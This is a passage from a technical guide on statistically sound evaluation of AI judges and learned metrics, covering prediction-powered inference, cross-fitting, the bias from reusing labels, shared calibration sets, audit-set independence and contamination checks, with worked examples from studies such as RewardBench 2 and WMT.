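Cross-fitting is worthwhile when the evaluator needs most of the labels for training, and training is automatic and takes little compute, as with a calibrator or a small learned metric. It also suits questions about training methods, such as whether a new way of training metrics beats the old one, where no single trained model matters much.

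A team training a reward model on 1,200 comparisons can combine sample splitting with cross-fitting. It reserves 75 prompts for the audit and cross-fits on the other 225 to choose its settings, so it doesn't need a separate tuning set. The final model then trains on 900 comparisons instead of 600, and the audit still tests the model the team will use, with a margin of 6.2 points.

The drug-discovery study had 30 labelled questions, too few for either sample splitting or cross-fitting to certify an evaluator. Cross-fitting with three folds of ten would have used all 30 for the audit, but for a yes-or-no verdict, the margin of error at 80% agreement would still be about 14 points.

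## Using the same labels to train a judge and to correct its scores

Many teams build a judge to measure something about another system, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would pass. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still get that share wrong. Suppose a judge and a person disagree on 16% of answers. The judge's pass rate is 16 points too high if it passes all of those answers, but exactly right if it passes half of them.

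A judge that wrongly passes 13% of answers and wrongly fails 3% agrees with people 84% of the time. It passes 75% of answers, while people would pass 65%. Agreement depends on the sum of the two error rates, but the error in the pass rate is their difference. A team can estimate that difference from human labels and subtract it from the judge's pass rate. But if the same labels were also used to train the judge, the estimated difference can shrink to zero.

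### Correcting an average with a few labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed the standard correction, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. The team averages the judge's verdicts on many unlabelled answers, then adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on a smaller labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

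Here *f* is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), *Y* is the human label, and *N* and *n* are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled answers. If the judge passes 75% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, and *Y* − *f* averages −0.10 over 300 labelled ones, the estimate is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

This estimate is unbiased if the team fixed the judge before using any of the 300 labels. Both sets of answers come from the same pool, so the judge's expected average verdict is the same on each. The formula adds one average and subtracts the other, so they cancel in expectation and leave the expected human label. This holds even if the judge is harsh, lenient or useless. Survey statisticians know the formula as the difference estimator, as Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*.

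The judge's quality does affect the precision:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

In the example this is 0.1875/10,000 + 0.15/300, which gives a 95% margin of error of 4.5 points. The 300 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.4 points. Without a judge, the team would need about 440 labels to match the corrected estimate's margin.

A sufficiently bad judge makes the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. A variant called PPI++ guards against this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a number λ, which the team chooses to minimise the estimate's variance. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best λ is about 0.69, which reduces the margin to 4.2 points. Teams usually estimate λ from the same labels that supply the correction, but fitting a single number to 300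 labels leaves little room for overfitting.

### How reuse cancels the correction

Now suppose the team fine-tunes the judge on its 300 labels until the judge reproduces every one. The difference between the human and judge labels on those answers is then always zero. The judge has no memorised labels for the other 10,000 answers, and it still passes 75% of them. The correction adds zero to 0.75, so the estimate stays ten percentage points above the true pass rate.

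The error does not show up in the confidence interval. With no variation left in the differences, only the first term of the variance remains, and the margin is 0.85 points. The team would report a pass rate between 74.2% and 75.8%. Scoring another million answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, use this case to explain why a judge needs to be evaluated on labels it wasn't trained on. On such labels, the differences would again average −0.10, and the estimate would return to 0.65.

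A judge that has memorised only some of its labels produces a milder version of the same error:

| Share of the 300 labels memorised | Correction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 points | 65% | 60.5% to 69.5% |
| Half | −5 points | 70% | 66.7% to 73.3% |
| All | 0 | 75% | 74.2% to 75.8% |

These figures assume that memorising leaves the verdicts on new answers unchanged and removes both kinds of error equally. The interval narrows as the estimate gets worse, and with half the labels memorised it already excludes the true 65%.

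The bias has a simple general form. Writing the trained judge with a hat, it is:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(\text{new answer})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(\text{training answer})\big]$$

Reusing the labels biases the corrected average only if the judge is more lenient or harsher on new answers than on the ones it trained on. Optimism about the judge's accuracy requires only that the judge match its training labels better than fresh ones. A judge whose errors on new answers cancel out on average could memorise all 300 labels and still give an unbiased average, but the confidence interval would be far too narrow.

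### Intervals that are too short without any bias

Lee and Kim's simulations are a case of exactly that. They drew populations of 500 points, labelled between 50 and 250 of them, and fitted a flexible curve to the labels by kernel ridge regression. They then estimated the population average with the formula above, either reusing the labels for the correction or cross-fitting with five folds. They did this 10,000 times per setting, for two true curves, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true average:

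| Labels | First curve, reused | First curve, cross-fitted | Second curve, reused | Second curve, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.9% | 91.7% | 41.8% | 91.3% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 93.7% | 70.0% | 93.4% |
| 150 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 83.4% | 95.5% |
| 250 | 93.9% | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.9% |

The average error was close to zero throughout. This kind of regression has a free intercept, so its predictions for the training points always have the same average as the labels. The correction was therefore zero in every run, as it is for the judge that memorises everything. The estimates stayed unbiased because the fitted curve was about as likely to be too high on new points as too low. We can't assume the same of a language model fine-tuned on 300 labels, because it may default to scoring new answers too generously.

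The intervals failed because they were too narrow. With 50 labels and the first curve, reusing the labels gave an average width of 0.83, while cross-fitting gave 1.97.

Lee and Kim also tested a remedy without folds. They fit the curve once and enlarged the variance estimate to account for the fitting, dividing the squared residuals by the number of labels minus the curve's effective number of parameters. With 50 labels, this raised coverage to 90.7% for the first curve and 91.5% for the second. But the adjustment depends on the type of predictor. Theirs is for kernel ridge regression, and there is no obvious equivalent for a fine-tuned language model.

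Using the predictions can give a valid interval that is still wider than one computed from the labels alone. Lee and Kim conclude that both remedies beat the plain average of the labels in every scenario, but their results for the second curve contradict this. With 50 labels, the cross-fitted intervals were 1.77 wide and the labels-only intervals 0.88, and the labels-only intervals were still narrower with 250 labels. The second curve has several sharp bumps close together, which are hard to locate from a few noisy points. A team with few labels should always compute the labels-only interval too.

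### Cross-prediction

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined the correction with cross-fitting, so that every label helps to train a judge and also helps to correct one. Write *f* with subscript *k* for the judge that trains without fold *k*, and *F* with subscript *k* for the labelled items in that fold. With *K* equal folds, their estimator is:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} f_k(\tilde X_u) + \frac{K}{n}\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(Y_i - f_k(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

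With 300 labels and five folds, the team trains five judges on 240 labels each. All five score the 10,000 unlabelled answers, and the team averages their verdicts. For the correction, the team compares each human label with the verdict of the one judge that wasn't trained on that label.

The proof that this estimate is unbiased works through one judge at a time. Judge *k* was not trained on the answers in fold *k* or on the unlabelled answers, so its expected verdict is the same on both. In the expected value of the estimate, each judge's expected verdict appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only the expected human label.

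Getting a valid interval is harder, because cross-fitted results are not independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that the usual interval becomes correct as the number of labels grows, if training is stable. They call training stable when judges trained on different samples of labels converge towards a common average judge, which need not be accurate. They estimate the variance by retraining on random subsets of the labels, 30 times in their synthetic tests. That is easy for the boosted trees they used there, but takes a lot of compute for a large reward model.

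Zrnic and Candès's main example estimates how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Field visits had supplied reliable labels for 3,192 parcels of land, and satellite images cover the whole forest. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels of 319, 638 or 957 parcels and hid the rest. They compared three methods: ten-fold cross-prediction, the same correction after an ordinary data split, and using the labels alone. Each method's intervals were meant to contain the true rate 90% of the time.

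Cross-prediction gave the narrowest intervals of the three. Its results also depended less on which parcels happened to have labels. With 319 labels, the ends of the intervals had these standard deviations across trials:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prediction | 1.58 points | 1.82 points |
| Data splitting | 2.00 points | 2.40 points |
| Labels only | 1.95 points | 2.32 points |

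Data splitting was no more stable than ignoring the satellite images. Only a tenth of the labels, about 32 parcels, went to training, and the other 287 went to the correction. Cross-prediction trained each model on about 287 parcels and used all 319 for the correction, so most of its advantage probably came from better models. A more even split might have narrowed the gap.

The ordering was similar when they used human annotations of galaxy images to estimate the share of spiral galaxies. With 10,000 labels, the ends of the interval varied by 0.29 points for cross-prediction and by 0.36 to 0.38 points for the other two methods.

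On the forest data, Zrnic and Candès also trained one model on all the labels and used the same labels to correct it. The resulting intervals were narrower than those from cross-prediction, but they contained the true rate less often than they should have. The shortfall was moderate and shrank as they added labels, much as in Lee and Kim's simulations. It was far larger when they left out the correction.

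### An exact guarantee for more than averages

Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the argument to a wide class of quantities, including differences between groups and averages for a population that differs from the labelled one. Their estimator multiplies each human-minus-judge difference by a weight set by the study's design, which is 1 for a plain average.

Suppose a company assigns each prompt to chatbot A or chatbot B by coin toss and wants to know how much higher people would rate A. The weight is +2 for a labelled answer from A and −2 for one from B, because each chatbot receives half the prompts. If reviewers label medical prompts more often than others, each medical answer gets a correspondingly smaller weight.

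With cross-fitting, the estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, "whatever algorithm produces these fits". Once a judge is trained, the labels in the fold left out of its training are still an ordinary random sample, so the argument for a judge fixed in advance applies directly. This result requires that the team know the weights exactly, that the labelled and unlabelled samples be independent, and that no judge train on the unlabelled answers it will score. The variances must be finite, which they always are for scores on a bounded scale.

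For the interval to be valid, the estimate must be right on average, and the judges must also converge to a fixed limit as labels accumulate. That limit can be wrong, and the judges can converge to it at any speed.

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the method on a real experiment in which 1,000 low-income Americans received 1,000 dollars a month for three years and another 2,000 received 50 dollars. Claude Opus 4.6 read each participant's answers to an initial survey and predicted outcomes such as income and savings under both payments. The researchers then pretended to know the real outcomes of only 10% of each group, and repeated this 500 times for 14 outcomes. The averages over the 14 outcomes were:

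| Method | Reduction in variance against labels only | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's predictions, used as they were | 19.6% | 95.0% |
| PPI++ | 21.0% | 94.9% |
| Models trained on the predictions, survey answers and other AI-generated features | 27.6% | 94.7% |

For the trained models, the reduction ranged from 15.3% to 45.6% depending on the outcome. The average reduction of 27.6% is equivalent to having about 38% more labels (1 / 0.724), compared with 24% more for the untrained predictions. A predictor trained on none of the study's labels therefore provided most of the benefit, so this team would have lost fairly little by not reusing labels.

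The trained version doesn't quite have the exact guarantee, because it uses the evaluation labels to choose how to blend several cross-fitted models. The coverage of 94.7% suggests that this did no visible harm, probably because the blend has only a few weights. Claude was also trained after the experiment's results were published, so its predictions may have been unusually good, although that would affect precision, not coverage. Opinions about chatbot answers are likely to be noisier than the labels here, which recorded people's actual circumstances, so a judge would have less to contribute.

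### When a team can skip the folds

Reusing labels without splitting them into folds can also give valid intervals. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove this for predictors that settle towards a fixed limit and fit their training labels hardly any better than new ones. This gap in fit must shrink faster than the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

They give two ways to ensure this. One is to restrict the variety of predictors that training could produce, so that none of them can follow the noise closely. The other is to require stability, meaning that if the team replaced one labelled item and retrained, the prediction for that item, and for any other, should barely change. The typical change, multiplied by √*n*, has to shrink towards zero as the number of labels, *n*, grows.

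In a linear regression with *p* parameters, changing an item's label moves its own prediction by about *p*/*n* of the change, so the quantity that has to be small is about *p*/√*n*. With 300 labels, that is 0.12 for two parameters and 5.8 for a hundred. For a judge that repeats its training labels, it is √300, or about 17. The theory gives no cut-off because it describes behavior as *n* grows, but a two-parameter calibration rule is clearly stable enough and a judge fine-tuned for many passes is not. Even for a stable predictor, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, whereas cross-fitting keeps the estimate exactly unbiased with any number of labels.

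Stability is hard to check when a person has rewritten the prompt after reading the disagreements, and folds are impractical too. The safe course is to tune on some labels and correct with the others, but this can cancel the benefit of having a judge. If the team in the example tunes on 100 labels and corrects with 200, its margin of error is 5.4 points, the same as if it had averaged all 300 human labels without the judge. Tuning is worthwhile only if it makes the judge noticeably better or uses few labels.

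### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists use a close relative of cross-prediction when they want to study how a human judgment varies with other facts, for example whether partisan news outlets print more opinion than centrist ones. *Beyond Hard Labels* traces this method, design-based supervised learning, to Egami and colleagues (2023). The researchers choose texts for human labelling with known probabilities and train a model on those labels, with cross-fitting. They then give every text in the collection an adjusted label:

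$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here *g* is the model's prediction, *π* is the probability of choosing the text for labelling, and *S* is 1 for chosen texts and 0 for the rest. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a text that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. If nobody labelled it, its adjusted label is 0.8. If someone labelled it "no", or 0, its adjusted label is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. The value falls so far below 0 because the corrections to the few chosen texts also have to account for the errors on all the others. The adjusted labels then go into an ordinary regression.

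Training a model on the labels doesn't always beat correcting the language model's output directly. *Beyond Hard Labels* compared the two over 2,000 random draws of labels, using the language models' probabilities for each category. On hate speech, with 300 labelled comments and GPT-5.6 Luna as the annotator, the typical error in the regression results was 4.8 percentage points with a trained model, 5.8 with the direct correction, and 5.2 with human labels alone. On news sentences, with only 100 labelled and Qwen3-32B as the annotator, the direct correction did better. The typical error was 11.3 points with a trained model, 9.8 with the direct correction, and 12.4 with human labels alone. When labels are that scarce, training on them may add more noise than it removes.

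### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) give the most detailed application to AI judges in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They had five chatbot configurations, one of them deliberately unhelpful, answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, scored every answer. They wanted to estimate the average score that an expensive reference would have given each configuration, using reference scores for only a small share of the answers.

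GPT-5, which was about 16 times as expensive as the judge, served as the reference instead of a group of people. The experiment therefore tests the statistics of the correction but does not measure how well either model matches human opinion.

Their method learns a calibration rule that turns the judge's score into an expected reference score. The rule can only rise as the score rises, and a version that first adjusts for the length of the answer ranked the configurations better. The estimate with its correction is:

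$$\hat\theta = \overline{r(S)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(Y_i - r_{-i}(S_i)\big)$$

*S* is the judge's raw score, *r* is the calibration rule, and the bar marks an average over all the answers. In the correction, *m* is the number of answers with reference labels, *Y* is the reference score, and *r* with subscript −*i* is a rule fitted without the fold containing item *i*. All the answers to a prompt are in the same fold, so the correction is properly cross-fitted. However, the average in front of it uses a rule fitted to all the labels. Landesberg and Narayan prefer this because it has lower variance.

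Because the two halves use different rules, the proof behind cross-prediction doesn't apply exactly. The rule fitted to all the labels may give slightly higher or lower predictions on average than the rules fitted to most of them, and nothing cancels that gap. The gap should be tiny when the rule is a simple rising curve. Lee and Kim allow the same mixture and prove that it works in large samples if the predictions converge to the true expected label.

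In the main comparison, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the judge's raw average never contained it in 50 repetitions. The raw average failed because the judge scores on a different scale from the reference, and the interval around a large sample of biased scores is narrow. This failure doesn't measure the effect of reusing labels, because the raw average used none.

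The more relevant comparison is between ways of computing the interval after calibration. With 1,000 prompts and reference labels for 5% of them, or about 50, the coverage was:

| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Treats the fitted rule as if it were known in advance | 21% |
| Adds the uncertainty of the rule, without the correction | 75% |
| Refits the rule on resampled data and applies the cross-fitted correction | 95% |

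Landesberg and Narayan attribute roughly 90% of the total variance at this label count to uncertainty about the rule, so an interval that ignores this uncertainty leaves out most of the variance. The cause was different in Lee and Kim's simulations, where memorised labels made the residuals too small. But in both cases, a team treats something it learned from a few labels as if it had been fixed beforehand.

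The labelled answers also have to resemble the rest. In a separate test on 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with the correction from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which estimates how often the judge errs on each kind of item. Their method's intervals were about nine times narrower when the labelled pairs resembled the test data. When they changed the labelled set so that the first answer won 30% of the comparisons, rather than about half as in the test data, their method's estimates were off by 14 points. The older correction's bias stayed under one point, because a judge's error rates can be the same in two datasets even if the first answer wins more often in one of them.

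### One calibration set for several models

That robustness depends on the judge making the same errors in both datasets. Teams often stretch this assumption further when they label one model's answers and use the resulting error rates to correct the judge's scores for every model they evaluate. This is also label reuse, but neither splitting nor cross-fitting helps, because the error rates still come from a different model's answers even if the labels are completely independent of the judge's training.

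Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. The correction starts from two rates: the share of correct answers that the judge passes, *q*₁, and the share of incorrect answers that it fails, *q*₀. If *p* is the share of all answers that the judge passes, the model's true accuracy is:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}, \qquad \text{where } J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

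*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If two models share the same rates, *q*₀ cancels, and the estimated difference between the models is the difference in their raw pass rates divided by *J*. Dividing by *J* also enlarges any part of the raw difference that comes from the judge treating the models differently.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplied the true labels. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, in points with 95% intervals, were:

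| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Same formula, one calibration set per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, one calibration set per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared calibration made a wrong estimate much worse. Mistral Large could separate right from wrong reasonably well in Qwen's answers (*J* of 0.38) but hardly at all in Gemma's (0.09). Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives the shared estimate of −33, so the calibration labels evidently came from Qwen's answers. The same calculation reproduces the shared estimate for the other judge, whose *J* for Qwen was 0.53.

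Separate calibration sets removed the confident error, but *J* was so close to zero for one model that the formula's intervals became too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead by a factor of about three. When a judge is nearly uninformative, PPI++ gives the judge's scores little weight and relies on the labelled answers. The overestimate was about the same with both judges, which suggests that Gemma happened to do unusually well in the labelled sample. Doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimates. PPI++ can't remove the bias from a shared calibration set either. Fiedler proves that only λ = 1/*J* would remove it, and that value turns PPI++ into the formula above.

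Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing a calibration set. This check clearly showed a difference in biology but not on maths questions, where the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges. Yet on those maths questions, the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other when the two models were practically tied, and the intervals around both estimates excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels was within about a point of the true gap.

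Sharing one calibration rule across configurations is sometimes harmless. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their rule to one configuration's answers and checked it on four others. For three of them, including a much larger model and one with a different system prompt, the average difference between the reference score and the calibrated judge score was close to zero. For the fourth, an unhelpful configuration, it was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their procedure does not report an average score in such a case.

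They suggest 50 to 200 labels per configuration for this check, enough to catch a failure of that size but not a subtle one. For the pass-or-fail judge in the earlier example, the average difference on 100 labels has a margin of error of 7.6 points, so a bias of five points would usually go unnoticed. If two chatbots are only a few points apart, the team needs enough labels on each to estimate its correction separately.

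## Keeping an audit set independent as the evaluator changes

Splitting the labels protects the first audit, but teams keep changing the evaluator afterward. They rewrite the prompt, switch to a newer language model or retrain on new labels, and the outputs it judges change too. Every new version needs an audit, and the audit labels can influence the next version each time they are used.

A team can limit this by handling its labels in a fixed order:

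| Step | Route of leakage it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give each item a role (training, tuning or audit) before anyone labels it | People move awkward items out of the audit after seeing their labels | Audit items can't fill gaps in the training data |
| 2. Draw audit items at random from the outputs the evaluator will judge | Developers, or the evaluator's own scores, pick items that flatter it | Rare failures seldom turn up |
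| 3. Hide the evaluator's verdicts from annotators | Annotators copy the evaluator | Labelling takes longer |
| 4. Store audit labels where developers can't read them | Labels end up in prompts, examples or training files | Someone else has to run the audit |
| 5. Log every query to the audit set | Repeated attempts go uncounted | Some administration |
| 6. Release only coarse results | Developers tune to small changes in the score | Developers get less guidance |
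| 7. Retire a used audit set into training and collect a new one | Small leaks add up over many audits | New labels every round |

### Roles that hold when new data arrives

Shuffling the prompts once works for a single batch of labels, but if labels keep arriving, a later comparison on an audit prompt could end up in the training set. The team can instead assign each prompt's role from a hash of its text, so that a new comparison on an old prompt gets the same role. For example, reserving prompts whose hash, written as a decimal number, ends in 00 to 19 would set aside about a fifth of them for the audit. The team should first convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation and extra spaces, since differences in any of these would change the hash. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026), which learns how to combine translation metrics, also fixed a deterministic split of each year's data, though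 only between training and validation.

Practice items that annotators have discussed belong in neither the training set nor the audit set. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests how judges respond when a text is altered, the annotators first practised on shared items, discussed them and then discarded them. Discussion helps annotators interpret the instructions the same way, but the labels they discuss are no longer independent, and keeping them would make agreement look too high.

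### Sampling from current outputs

Using an evaluator can change the outputs it scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that rankings based on automatic metrics may favour systems that use such metrics to choose among candidate translations. These systems output the candidate the metric scores highest, which is sometimes one it overrates. An audit set of older translations would contain few such cases, so the audit could miss the problem.

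Random sampling finds few rare failures, so many teams balance the sample by the judge's verdicts. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks for AI agents, audited 225 answers that its judge had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect. The annotators disagreed with 22 of the "correct" verdicts and nine of the "incorrect" ones, for an agreement of 93.1% and a kappa of 0.86. These figures describe an even mix of verdicts. If the judge marked only one answer in ten correct in normal use, the same labels would imply an agreement of:

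$$0.1 \times \frac{203}{225} + 0.9 \times \frac{216}{225} \approx 0.954$$

Kappa would fall to 0.77. A balanced sample does no harm if the team knows how common each verdict is and reweights the results, but the team should publish the reweighted figures.

Reweighting matters just as much when several judges share the sample. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) balanced its samples by Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and then compared that model with two other judges. If Gemini accepts most claims in practice, the samples contain too many claims it rejected, and the three judges may not make mistakes equally often on those claims. The unweighted scores may therefore rank the judges differently than scores on ordinary claims would.

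### Labelling without seeing the verdict

If annotators can see the evaluator's verdict, it influences their labels. Suppose an evaluator would agree with independent annotators 80% of the time, but the annotators accept its verdict on 30% of items. Measured agreement rises to 86% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8). Agreement would rise in the same way if the evaluator had learned from the labels, because the covariance between a verdict and a label doesn't depend on which one influenced the other.

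To keep human labels independent of the judge, several studies from 2026 hid its outputs from annotators. *Contextual Candour*, which examines how language models share sensitive information with people in different roles, also hid which method had produced each response, so that annotators could not favour the new one. In *Tiny Moves*, raters could not see each other's labels either. In *LongDS-Bench*, annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the judge's score or its reasons.

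*Tiny Moves* and *LongDS-Bench* both gave people the same instructions as the judge. That is harmless if the task is to check a response against a known answer, but riskier if developers have tuned the instructions on earlier labels. If a developer had added a bad rule to match one annotator's mistake, the new annotators would follow that rule too, and would agree with the judge for that reason. Annotators should work from guidelines that the team wrote before it started tuning.

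Labels from a second language model would not provide an independent audit, though they would be cheaper than labels from human annotators. As *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out, a judge that shares a blind spot with the labelling model would appear correct on the cases both get wrong.

### Ten attempts at one audit set

A simple script can keep the audit labels separate by storing them and returning only a result. Developers then cannot see the judge's mistakes on the audit items, so they need a tuning set where they can study its mistakes.

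*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that tools for building judges rarely keep the data for aligning a judge separate from the data for validating it. The paper applies this criticism to a group of research tools that includes EvalLM and MetricMate, but doesn't identify which of them are exceptions. A team can still use such a tool if it keeps the audit labels in a file that the tool never imports.

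The query log complements the coarse results by recording how many audits the team has run, which affects the chance of a false pass. Suppose a team wants at least 80% agreement and has 300 audit labels. For a judge whose true agreement is exactly 80%, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the judge would pass a threshold of 83.8% about 5% of the time. If the team audits ten such judges in turn and stops at the first pass, the chance that one passes is about 40%, assuming their mistakes are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

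If the team decides beforehand to allow ten attempts, it can give each attempt a tenth of the 5% risk, which raises the pass mark to 85.9%. This correction works only if the developer learns nothing from a failed audit except that it failed. The ten judges are then the same ones the developer could have listed in advance. Exact scores would let the developer base each version on earlier results, and correcting for ten attempts would no longer be enough. The reusable holdout releases more information than this, but it needs far more labels.

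More good judges also fail at the stricter mark. A judge with a true agreement of 85% would pass a given audit about a third of the time, compared with 72% at the lower mark. Teams therefore have a reason to plan for fewer attempts and to test doubtful versions on the tuning set.

### Hashes, shared phrases and embeddings

Before an audit, the team should compare the audit items with everything that went into the evaluator. File names and dataset names aren't enough, since the captioning collections held the same items under different ones. The comparison has to use the content itself:

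| Check | Two items match if | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Every character or pixel is the same | A changed comma, an image saved again | Almost none |
| N-gram match | They share a run of *n* words, often 7 to 13 | Paraphrases, translations, very short texts | Stock phrases |
| Embedding similarity | Their vectors point in nearly the same direction, for example with a cosine above 0.95 | Looser paraphrases | Questions that differ only in a number or a name |

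In n-gram matching, short runs of words flag common phrases, while long runs miss copies with a few words changed. Prompts shorter than the run can't be matched at all. RewardBench 2 gives the example prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has six words, so a search for seven-word runs would miss even an exact copy.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers, which are models that decide whether a question needs an expensive language model or a cheap one, mainly on human votes from Chatbot Arena. It compared benchmark questions with the training data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It dropped from the evaluation every question that had a similarity of at least 0.95 to anything in the training data.

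That cut-off catches only near-copies. For questions from the knowledge test MMLU, similarity to the closest training example averaged just 0.48. Ong and colleagues then added about 1,500 questions from MMLU's validation set to the training data, which raised the average to 0.57. One router's improvement over random routing on MMLU rose from 4.9% to 19.5%. This was legitimate training on the task, but it shows that training data far below the cut-off can strongly affect a score. Similarity values also differ between embedding models, so a team should read some pairs just above and just below its cut-off instead of simply adopting 0.95.

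Once a check finds matches between the training and audit sets, the team can delete them from either set. Deleting audit items, as Ong and colleagues did, requires no retraining. But common questions are the most likely to match, so the remaining audit set may contain too many unusual ones. Deleting training items keeps the audit sample random but requires retraining the evaluator.

Auditors can't search a company's secret training data for the audit labels. So for a judge built on a commercial model, the only labels certain to be new are those that people write after the model's training has ended.

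### The unseen prompts of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* tries to avoid overlap by drawing about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. It also compares the prompts with 20 widely used language model benchmarks to ensure that none overlap. It does this because a reward model's score is supposed to predict how well language models will do after training with it, and shared questions could make that prediction look more accurate than it is. Using unpublished prompts is the main protection against a separate risk, overlap with reward models' training data.

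The labels are less independent than the prompts. People verified every maths and safety item, but on factual questions two language models decided which answers were accurate, and people checked only a sample. A judge related to those models may make the same mistakes.

Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but the new benchmark is harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much leakage raised the earlier scores. Models usually have to pick the best of four answers instead of two, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Comparing the two versions of the larger Skywork model is a better way to check for leakage. On the original benchmark, the version trained without most of the prompts that overlapped with it scored half a point higher. On RewardBench 2, that version scored half a point lower, 75.3% against 75.8%. If the overlap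 had inflated the first version's original score by much, the first version should have fallen behind on RewardBench 2's unseen prompts, but it scored slightly higher.

Published prompts don't stay unseen, and a public benchmark becomes a tuning set for developers once they use it to compare designs, even if this inflates scores only slightly. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a reward from rubrics, an overall score and automatic checks, and compared six combinations of these on RewardBench 2. The full combination scored 85.1%, one point above the best trained reward model in their comparison. Choosing the best of six combinations adds little inflation on a benchmark of this size, and the lead is smaller than the score's margin of error, which is nearly two points.

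### New human ratings every year at WMT

The translation conference WMT avoids this ageing by collecting new labels for every contest. WMT (2026) let entrants train their metrics on any data and pointed them to human judgments going back to 2008. It released the new translations on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August, but the human ratings that would decide the ranking were not due to be complete until around September. Entrants could not train on those ratings or look them up, because most or all of them did not exist yet.

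Teams couldn't learn anything about them from the public leaderboard either. It compared each entry with scores from simple automatic metrics, and its only purpose was to confirm that the upload had worked. Teams could upload at most ten times and keep two final systems. In a new task on spotting error-free translations, WMT also asked entrants not to try to improve their leaderboard position, because a higher position would only have meant closer agreement with an automatic reference.

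After each year's audit, its labels can be used to build later evaluators. The 2025 ratings were among the training data offered in 2026, and WMT (2025) had recommended the 2024 data as a development set. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* used ten years of ratings from past audits. Researchers outside WMT can copy this design, but with less protection. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* fitted its weights to ratings from 2021 to 2024 and tested them on the 2025 ratings, which were already public, so readers have to trust that nobody consulted them early.

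The 2025 contest shows why new ratings are worth having. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that three baselines never trained on human ratings ranked highest at scoring individual passages, ahead of trained metrics that had done well in recent years. One of the baselines, chrF, only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. The trained metrics had probably learned to score the shorter texts and more familiar languages of previous years, and a held-out part of the old data would not have revealed this weakness. The result does not indicate that leaked labels had inflated the earlier results, since those contests also used new ratings.

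The sampling may have contributed to this result. To save effort, people rated only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. Texts chosen this way could favour chrF, although the other two leading baselines compare embeddings instead of characters. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

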